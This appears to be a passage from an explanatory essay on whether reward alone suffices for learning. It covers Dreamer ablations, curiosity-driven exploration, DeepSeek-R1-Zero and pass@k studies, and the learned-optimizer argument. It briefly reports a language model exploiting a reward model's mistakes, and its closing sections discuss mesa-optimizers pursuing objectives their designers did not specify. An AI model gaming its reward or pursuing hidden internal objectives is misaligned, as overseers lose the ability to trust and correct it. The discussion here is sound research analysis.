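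The benefit also depends on whether the test involves new levels or new tasks. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) found that self-supervised losses helped MuZero on unfamiliar levels of games it had trained on, but did not find the same consistent benefit when a simulated robot arm had to perform new tasks. Predicting images may teach an agent how a world looks and moves, but a new task can also require actions that its data doesn't cover.

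### Removing one signal from Dreamer

The Dreamer agents allow a more direct comparison, because reward and image prediction both train the same world model. The model encodes each image into an internal state and learns to predict the next state from the agent's action. A decoder reconstructs the image from the state, and other parts of the network predict the reward and whether the run will continue. The actor and critic then train on short sequences generated by the world model. In the real environment, the agent follows its policy without using the world model to plan ahead.

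Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games, blocking one training signal for its internal states at a time and comparing each result with the full agent's.

| Training signal blocked | Games with a better score | Tied | Games with a worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 3 | 1 | 51 |
| Reward prediction | 15 | 18 | 22 |

The agent did worse on nearly every game when its internal states were learned without the image signal. When they were learned without the reward signal, it did worse on 22 games and better on 15, so reward contributed much less to those states. But the actor and critic still learned from reward in both versions, and without it nothing would have trained them to favor one action over another.

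The comparison also puts reward at a greater disadvantage than it may seem. DreamerV2 never trains its world model on the critic's value estimates, so with the images blocked, reward could shape the internal states only through the prediction of immediate rewards. In the maze, a model that always predicts 0 is right at every step but the last, so training does little to make it distinguish one junction from another. The actor–critic agents that learned Sokoban also trained their networks on value estimates, which vary from one square to the next.

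DreamerV3 comes closer to a fair test. Hafner and colleagues repeated the experiment on 14 varied tasks, this time including the gradients from value prediction in the reward signal. Their learning curves again showed that performance depended mainly on image reconstruction.

Even this version doesn't compare Dreamer with a good agent designed to learn from reward alone. Another part of Dreamer's training objective pushes its internal states to be easy to predict, and a state that contains no information is easy to predict. Reconstruction counteracts this by forcing the state to describe the image. Blocking reconstruction also removes this safeguard against empty states, which may account for some of the drop in performance.

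The best-known result for DreamerV3 comes from Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave the agent 1 point for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond, and added or subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health it regained or lost. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, while three model-free agents averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, and none of the other agents did. Even at the end of training, though, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of runs.

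These agents differ in much more than image prediction, so the scores can't show how much of the lead came from it. Comparisons with MuZero have the same limitation. In the Atari game Private Eye, DreamerV3 scored 26,432 and MuZero 100, but in Asterix MuZero scored 879,375 and DreamerV3 441,763. The 12 milestones also made the reward much less sparse than a reward for diamonds alone.

### When predicting the reward works better

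A squared pixel error weights every pixel equally. In a 64-by-64 image, an object that covers 16 pixels accounts for only 0.4% of the pixels, even if the whole task is to pick it up. *FOCUS* (2025), a paper on world models for robot arms, found that a Dreamer model often lost small objects when it reconstructed a scene, especially if they had little contrast with the background. In scenes with a can or a banana, it turned each object into a blur. The paper's own model represents objects separately and reconstructs them much more accurately. Reward could also correct this weakness by training a network to focus on the pixels that matter for the task, provided that the agent touched the object often enough to earn reward.

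In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument for predicting reward. They study agents that improve machine-learning programs by writing many versions and running them to see which scores best. A run can take hours, so it helps to guess beforehand which of two programs will score better. An agent could predict how each program would run and then compare the predictions, or it could predict the winner directly.

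The first method provably can't beat the best possible version of the second. The agent computes its prediction from the task and the code, which it already has, so the prediction adds no new evidence about which program will win. Simulating the run also introduces errors that may build up over its stages.

They illustrate the danger with two programs that succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Each program's log contains one digit for success, followed by ten digits that have no bearing on it. The irrelevant digits are 1 with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse one. Suppose a very simple model uses one number per program to predict all eleven digits. The best fit is

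$$\frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85$$

so the model always picks the worse program. The same model would choose correctly if it learned to predict only success. A larger model could predict both kinds of digit, but any model with limited capacity may spend it on the wrong part of its data.

Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of programs whose results they knew. This raised its accuracy on 12,438 new pairs from 54.5% to 79.4%. General-purpose language models were right on 53–62% of pairs of the same kind. The trained model's accuracy was 71.5% on pairs where neither program had appeared in training. Using it in place of most runs made three programming agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, and their average scores either rose or fell by at most 0.01.

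This is good evidence that an agent needn't predict everything that happens, which the principle of value equivalence also implies. It is less useful for comparing reward with self-supervised prediction. The general-purpose models had no training on the 5,000 results, so part of the gap comes from the extra data. The best-performing model had also learned to read programs by predicting text before it saw any of these rewards. Every training pair came with a result, so the model never had to explore to find its first reward.

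The proof also covers only how an agent makes decisions, not how it learns. A predicted image adds nothing to what the agent already knows when it makes a choice, but a real image that arrives during training is new evidence, and learning from it may improve the agent's later decisions.

### Rewards for curiosity

An agent can also use prediction to create its own reward. Suppose the maze robot predicts $\hat\phi_{t+1}$, a summary of the next image, and then computes the true summary $\phi_{t+1}$. A simple curiosity reward is the error,

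$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The robot gets a large reward for entering a new room and a smaller one each time it returns, so it looks for rooms it can't yet predict. In the row of 20 rooms, this reward could replace the exploration rule that somebody otherwise had to give the robot. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic because it comes from the agent's own learning and not from a task. A known weakness is that a flickering lamp stays unpredictable and could keep the robot watching it forever. Some methods therefore train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. The predictions for the lamp eventually converge as the models learn that it flickers at random, so the reward for watching it fades.

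Intrinsic reward doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The robot uses reinforcement learning to maximize a single number, as Silver and colleagues propose, but both that number and the robot's knowledge of the maze come from self-supervised prediction. The reward's main role is to determine which data the robot collects.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) make this division explicit. They gave DreamerV3 agents 24 intrinsic rewards from three families. Curiosity rewards favour whatever the agent can't yet predict, entropy rewards favour states it has rarely visited, and competency rewards favour behaviour with clearly distinguishable results. The researchers blocked gradients from the intrinsic rewards from reaching the world model, so a reward could affect the model only by changing where the agent went. They also compared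 image reconstruction with two methods that have no decoder.

After exploring without a task, the agents got a new actor and critic, which learned a task inside the world model before practising it in the environment. On 25 simulated control tasks in which the agents sensed their own joints, many of the intrinsic rewards led to scores as good as those of agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, the best combination reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Curiosity with image reconstruction was the best combination overall, but other combinations did better in some settings.

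Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise in Craftax itself. The best agent had explored with a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current run by novelty over the agent's whole life.

| Agent | Steps without task reward | Steps of task practice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0.5 million | 5.9 |
| Explored first | 5 million | 0.5 million | 15.8 |
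| Trained from scratch | 0 | 3.11 million | 15.8 |

The agent that explored first needed less than a sixth as much practice on the task as an agent that started on it at once. But with exploration included, it took more steps in total, 5.5 million compared with 3.11 million. If exploration reduced practice by as much on each later task, the agent that explored first would be ahead by the second, with 6 million total steps instead of 6.22 million. Curiosity is therefore most useful to an agent that doesn't know what it will have to do. Animals are often in that position, and Keller and colleagues cite earlier work in which an intrinsic reward with two timescales of novelty reproduced the exploration and brain activity of zebrafish.

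A world model learned through exploration can also mislead a policy trained in it. In Craftax, training a new policy for longer inside the fixed world model improved its first attempts up to a point, but made it worse at learning from later practice. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model represented familiar situations well and the next stages of the game poorly, so longer training committed the policy to behavior suited to the familiar ones.

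### Learning speed and eventual ability

Most of these experiments show that adding a prediction loss gives an agent a higher return than training on reward alone for the same number of steps, but they compare the two at only one point in training or over a fairly short range. They don't show that the agent trained on reward alone would still have a lower return however long training lasted.

When researchers train both kinds of agent for longer, the agents sometimes turn out to differ mainly in how fast they learn. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 scored higher after 100 million steps than two model-free agents did after 1 billion. Those older agents also learned, and their designers had not aimed for efficiency. In UNREAL's mazes, the agent that reconstructed images learned faster at first than the one that didn't, but finished with a lower score.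 In Craftax, the agent that started from scratch reached the same score as the one that had explored first, but it was also a DreamerV3 agent that reconstructed images, so the comparison measures the benefit of exploring early rather than the benefit of prediction.

A difference in speed may still determine what an agent can learn in practice, especially if it controls a robot and each step wears out the motors or risks an accident. The Minecraft agents that found no diamonds in 100 million steps might have found some in 10 billion, but nobody has shown that they would.

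These results mainly weaken the sole-signal reading of "enough", one of the four, which is that reward is the only training signal an agent needs. Silver and colleagues never asserted this reading. The results are good evidence that learning from images with reward alone is often inefficient, but not that it must fail.

On their terms, DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning agent that predicts images in order to get more reward. Its success in Minecraft therefore mildly supports the learning conjecture, although Byrnes could equally cite it as an example of the mixed system he expects. The comparisons don't bear on the demand claim, because finding a diamond requires the same knowledge however the agent acquired it.

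The explanatory reading is harder to defend. Keller and colleagues' agents had useful world models before they received any task reward, so task reward can't explain why those models formed. A defender could credit the intrinsic reward, but it only sent the agents to places where they could learn from prediction. Or the defender could point out that the researchers chose curiosity and a prediction loss because agents with both tend to score well later. Reward would then explain the ability through a designer's choices or, for an animal, through evolution. Byrnes considers this version of the hypothesis trivial.

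## What language models show about prediction and reward

The Dreamer agents learned from reward and from images at the same time. Large language models are first pre-trained on text, which produces a base model, and later trained with reinforcement learning, so it is easier to see what each kind of training contributes. They are the hardest case for the sole-signal reading of "enough" because they learn a great deal about almost every subject, most of it before they receive any reward.

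### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a well-known test of how much reward can add. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples. The researchers skipped this stage because they suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

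The training problems came from mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the answer. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

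$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

This number, the advantage, replaces the return in the policy gradient. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also become much longer. It checked its work and tried other approaches more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The researchers had not directly rewarded these changes in how it answered, but they did influence the timing. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000,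 and at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length, after which both accuracy and length jumped.

The model's general knowledge changed much less than its mathematics.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4% | 68.9% |
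| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 58.6% | 46.6% |

The gain on SimpleQA is unlikely to come from new facts, since rewards for mathematics and code provide very little information about obscure facts. The model probably became better at recalling facts from its earlier training. It became worse at following instructions, presumably because the reward depended on only one format.

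R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers found that language mixing got steadily worse in a smaller model during training unless they added a reward for keeping to one language. Adding that reward slightly reduced the model's coding performance. The mixing fits the 2021 paper's account of language as a way of influencing other agents, because the reward for a correct answer didn't depend on whether anyone could read the reasoning. But the model had learned both languages from text, and training it for correct answers weakened part of that skill.

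### What the base model supplied

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes some of the success to pre-training. The pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, this let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

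To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first such model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME. The version its developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So reward can produce long reasoning in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output, although this model had been trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

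Early on, the researchers tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and it failed on both. The models' answers got longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores barely improved. The researchers blame the models' limited capacity. Size can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no bigger than the smaller of the two. Its mathematical pre-training probably helped.

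A network with random weights would be far less likely to earn a reward. Suppose it had to produce five particular tokens in a row to state an answer in the right form, and it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Its chance of doing so at any given point in the text would be 1 in $10^{25}$, so it would almost certainly never have earned a reward in R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. The obstacle is the same as in the maze with 20 rooms, but on a much larger scale.

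DeepSeek's researchers also tried to copy AlphaZero's method by adding a tree search guided by a value network. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and they couldn't train a value network accurate enough to keep improving the model. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result, they used a reward model trained on preferences. During long training, the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its reward rose while its programming got worse. The researchers therefore relied on human examples for tasks that a program couldn't check, and kept the reinforcement learning short.

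### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

R1-Zero's scores don't tell us whether reward taught it new ways to reason or made it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt will do so with probability

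$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training changes it so that it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 5% to 60%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 96% to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

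Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reward did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up as $k$ increased and usually overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics problems than its reward-trained version. A smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

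They also followed a model with 7 billion parameters through training on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training with reward doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They attribute this to how the model explores. A pre-trained model's attempts are sensible enough to earn some rewards, but nearly all are of kinds that pre-training already made likely.

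Some of their results support only a weaker conclusion. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the test problems. The best scored 69.7%, which amounts to about five more problems than the base model solved. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six did slightly better than the base model. Moderate training therefore hardly changed the range of problems the model could solve. The clear losses came later in training, when accuracy was still rising quickly on the training problems but only slowly on new ones.

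Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess can hardly ever pass all the tests. Guessing may inflate the scores for mathematics, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

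By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns to predict a stronger model's answers, improved on the base model at every $k$. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar advantage for distillation on single attempts. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but a model of the same size and family reached 72.6% by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. At this size, prediction led to better results than reward. However, DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its own skill through reinforcement learning, so reward had helped to produce the text that the distilled model imitated.

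### Overtraining and newly solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, has fallen. Training often uses eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, which already puts its pass@256 on that problem at almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can barely raise that figure, but it still makes the model's most common answers more common. This can make the model less likely to find the unusual answers that other problems require.

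In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts, but it also lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, which hid the gains in the overall score.

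When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such problems have no effect under DeepSeek's formula, because all eight answers get an advantage of 0. In Chen and colleagues' setup, a wrong answer gets −1, so training can still make the failed answers less likely and leave more probability for others, including correct ones.

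This is good evidence that pass@256 doesn't fully measure what training has added, but weaker evidence that reward created the new solutions. A base model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

Other papers are divided in the same way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, because these are the ones it can lose the ability to solve. The paper proposes a way to preserve that ability, but says that the method does not discover kinds of solution that the base model lacks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*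 (2026) examines models' internal representations and concludes that reward changed which answers the models gave, but not how they represented errors in arithmetic.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, calls its small experiment "decisive". After reinforcement learning, a model with 14 billion parameters improved by 2.1 percentage points on single attempts, but its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole drop could be a single problem.

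A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the success of reinforcement learning as "highly contingent" on how close the base model already is to solving the task. The evidence in late 2026 seems to show that reward mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability. This evidence comes mainly from fairly small models. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, and they leave open whether much longer training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

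### When an ability is already there

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small, which complicates both sides' assumption that there is a definite set of problems a base model can solve. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so they count only the problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

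If a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. Training that raises its success rate on each step to 95% would let it complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model could in principle write the whole proof before this training, but it would almost certainly fail to do so in 256 attempts, and probably even in 100,000.

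The untrained robot in the maze with 20 rooms had the same one in a million chance of getting out, and we would normally say that it learned the route, not that training brought out a route it already had. Any behavior learned by policy gradient had some chance of occurring before training, so a model's having had some chance of success can't show that reward taught it nothing. The case that the ability was already there is much stronger when the base model succeeds once in 20 attempts than when it succeeds once in a million.

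### Using reward to learn from text

Pre-training could itself use reward. Suppose the model guesses the next token of a text, earning 1 if the guess matches the real token $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is $\pi_\theta(y)$, the probability it gives to the real token, and the policy gradient is on average

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Ordinary pre-training uses $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ without the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ in front. For each token, both methods move the weights in the same direction, but the reward method's average update is smaller when the model gives the token a low probability. At the start, when 100,000 tokens are equally likely, that update is 100,000 times smaller than in pre-training, and it comes from the one guess in 100,000 that is right. Once the model gives the real token a probability of 0.5, the update is half as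 large.

Reward is thus a poor way to start learning language from text, but a more reasonable one for a model that already predicts well. Even if a model did learn language from text by reward alone, that would do little to settle whether the hypothesis is true. It would fit the sole-signal reading, but the reward would come from comparing the model's guesses with text that people wrote, so the model would still be learning by prediction. The 2021 paper instead describes an agent that learns to speak because speaking helps it to get food or sell things, and none of the language models in these studies learned language that way.

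### What Silver and Sutton now propose

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton acknowledge that language models trained on human data have become extremely general, but they predict that the next generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". The Decoder links the paper to Sutton's 2019 essay, which argued that the biggest advances in artificial intelligence had come from systems with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing power.

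Sutton was more critical of language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that they learn to imitate people and have no goal in the world that would let them find out whether they are right. Patel suggested that imitation could give an agent a good starting point for learning from experience, but Sutton disagreed.

R1-Zero supports Patel's view. Pre-training gave it a starting point from which it could earn rewards, and the rewards gave it a goal with checkable results. It only partly answers Sutton, because the goal was to solve exercises people had collected and the model stopped learning when training ended. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a sceptical commentary, includes the reply that a larger system could keep learning even if the language model inside it did not.

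Sutton's slides for a Deep RL Course quote the 2021 hypothesis and then define knowledge in terms of prediction: "to know is to predict experience". By this definition, a robot that learns to predict its next camera image gains knowledge. A language model instead predicts what people wrote about their experience. Sutton therefore disagrees with the developers of language models mostly about where the data should come from, not about prediction in general.

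LeCun, by contrast, wants prediction to supply nearly all of an agent's knowledge and reward to add only a little. Yue and colleagues reach a similar view of today's language models, in which pre-training supplies the ability and reward makes it easier to use. But they suggest that better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment, could produce reasoning that the base model lacks, and they cite Silver and Sutton's essay as a description of agents that learn this way.

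Silver is now testing the idea at his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Investors backed the company although it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. NVIDIA says it is working with the company on computing infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They work for Sequoia, one of the investors, so their description is a statement of ambition rather than evidence that the plan will work. The plan is more radical than what Silver has written with Sutton. The 2021 paper allowed agents to learn by watching others, and the 2025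 essay says only that experience will be the main source of learning.

Even this plan doesn't rule out self-supervised prediction, because an agent without human data could still learn to predict its own observations. The agent's success would support the sole-signal reading only if it was also trained without a prediction loss.

### One route that works

Language models show that training on prediction and then on reward can produce a system with wide knowledge and considerable skill in mathematics and programming. They also show that knowledge learned from text can make a sparse reward usable. R1-Zero could learn from a single check after thousands of tokens because its base model already solved some of the problems.

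This doesn't show that an agent needs to start with text. Developers had trillions of words available, and training a network to predict them was far more efficient than waiting for a random network to receive its first reward. Both would be true whether or not an agent could eventually learn language from reward in a suitable environment.

Humans developed language without any existing text to learn from. But this doesn't show that reward alone is enough, because evolution had already shaped human brains, and those brains probably also learn by prediction. It also doesn't show whether a machine could repeat the process in a practical amount of time.

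A test of reward alone would need an environment with several agents, whereas R1-Zero's contained problems but no other agents to communicate with. The agents would have to start without human text or a prediction loss and receive more reward when they understood one another. Early, crude signals would also have to bring some benefit, or the agents would face the same wait for a first reward as the robot in the maze.

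## What the dispute implies for learned optimizers

Designers choose the reward an agent trains on, but they don't directly choose the trained network's goals, if it has any. Some researchers argue that training for high performance tends to produce networks that run their own internal searches, guided by objectives the designers didn't specify. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is relevant to this argument because it concerns the abilities an agent needs to earn high reward.

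### Optimizers inside a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. It calls the training objective the base objective and the network's internal objective the mesa-objective.

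Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings and can't be inferred from its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. One can describe any system as maximizing some quantity, such as its similarity to itself, so an agent that earns high reward isn't necessarily an optimizer.

The maze robot that plans at junction A is an optimizer because it compares the predicted value of going ahead, 0.81, with that of turning left, 0. If its designer programmed this comparison, it is not a learned optimizer. A model-free robot that makes the same choice out of habit is not an optimizer.

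### Conditions that favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search mainly in varied environments, and give a simple model of why. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the agent will face $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations as ready-made habits. The best amount of search is

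$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

To see how this works, let $P$ be 10,000 and let a search of $x$ bits cost $x^2$ bits to build.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation from habits alone | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

With two situations, search is hardly worth building. With 200, it doubles the optimization available in each, and training should spend everything on it.

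Assuming that situations have nothing in common exaggerates the effect. Sokoban levels, for example, all have the same rules, so a habit learned on one level helps on thousands of others. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis a toy model with questionable assumptions.

Another argument for expecting learned optimizers is that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. The instructions for solving any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze, so a training process that strongly favoured short programs might find a general maze solver even if it only ever used one maze. The blind navigation agents trained in a single house memorized their routes instead. Their training did little to favour compact policies, so this result doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that ordinary training may not favour compactness strongly enough for the argument to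 apply.

Gradient descent also has to reach the search algorithm through a series of small changes, most of which improve performance. This could be difficult if a partial search algorithm performs no better than none. A large network with a memory is more likely to learn search, because it can store intermediate results and continue the computation at the next step. A penalty on computing time makes learned search less likely. So does a search procedure supplied by the designers, because the network then gains less by learning its own.

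### The selection argument

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agency, uses the term "selection theorem" for a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process needn't be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, and a market in which bad traders go bankrupt. *Some existing selection theorems* begins its list with the Gooder Regulator Theorem, Wentworth's attempt to repair Conant and Ashby's result.

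A selection theorem for learned optimizers would have to show that successful agents search internally. Nobody has proved one for neural networks trained on reward. The informal argument has four premises:

1. An agent can't get high reward in its training environment without planning.
2. The designers haven't supplied the planning, so the network has to learn it.
3. Training on reward can find weights that plan.
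4. The planning it finds is a search guided by an objective represented inside the network.

Silver and colleagues directly support the idea that high reward requires planning by including planning among the abilities a squirrel needs. This is the demand claim applied to planning, and it has the same weakness, since they illustrate it without proving it. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't prove it either, because an agent's policy can encode a world model that the agent never uses to plan. Harwood and colleagues similarly state that they make no claim about the form a world model takes.

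The 2021 hypothesis gives no reason to expect that an agent's network will have to learn to plan. It applies to any agent, including one with a hand-written planner, such as AlphaZero, the paper's main example.

The learning conjecture bears on whether training can find a planner. Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward, any ability that its environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear in that behaviour. But they assume that learning never gets stuck, and whether it does is the problem of reachability. Their conclusion also concerns behaviour, so a large collection of habits that produced the same actions as a planner would satisfy it.

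The hypothesis doesn't address whether a planner has an objective of its own. Someone could, without contradiction, accept everything in the 2021 paper and deny that training on reward will ever produce a learned optimizer.

### If prediction supplies the world model

If LeCun and Byrnes are right that an agent has to get most of its knowledge from self-supervised prediction, then reward only has to select a way of using an existing world model, rather than build the whole planner. Training on reward could therefore still produce a learned optimizer.

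Pre-training could make the conclusion more likely in one respect, by making a planner easier to reach through gradient descent. Comparing two predicted futures doesn't help a network that has learned nothing about its environment, because its predictions are useless. If the network already predicts well, even a crude comparison may improve its choices immediately, and gradient descent would then tend to strengthen the comparison.

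The small amount of information in reward is also less of an obstacle when the world model already represents the possible goals. Suppose the maze robot's model represents 1,000 of them, such as the exit, a green sign or the warmest room. Selecting one takes about 10 bits, so ten suitable pass-or-fail results could be enough, whereas teaching the robot to see might take a million results. But if every exit in training has a green sign over it, no number of training runs will show whether the robot is heading for exits or for green signs.

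A designer who relies on prediction may also build in the planner, as LeCun proposes. The network then does not need to learn to search, although it may still learn the objective that guides the search. MuZero, for example, searches with a procedure its designers wrote but evaluates the results with learned estimates of reward and value. Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in training a model directly to predict the base objective, because training then favours accurate predictions even where inaccurate ones would happen to produce good actions. They warn that the predictions could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

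Language models might also learn to search by being trained to predict text. People often plan, so a network that predicts what they write may need to model planning, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same machinery for its own planning. But it could also model people's planning without using that machinery to pursue goals of its own.

| | Reward trains the whole network | The agent also predicts its own observations | Pre-training on human text, then reward |
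|---|---|---|---|
| Where world knowledge comes from | Reward and value estimates | Mostly prediction | Mostly text |
| Where a search could come from | The network learns it because it increases reward | The designers supply it, or reward selects it | Human reasoning in the text, which reward strengthens |
| What shapes the objective | Reward, and whatever accompanied reward in training | The same, limited by what the world model represents | Goals that people express in text, the prompt, and then reward |

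DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits the last column. After training on reward, it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, which is a kind of search in text. Its written reasoning also served as memory, one of the conditions that favour learned search. But it searched for the answer to whatever problem was in its prompt, so its behaviour is weak evidence of a fixed objective stored in its weights.

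### A lookup table and the Sokoban planner

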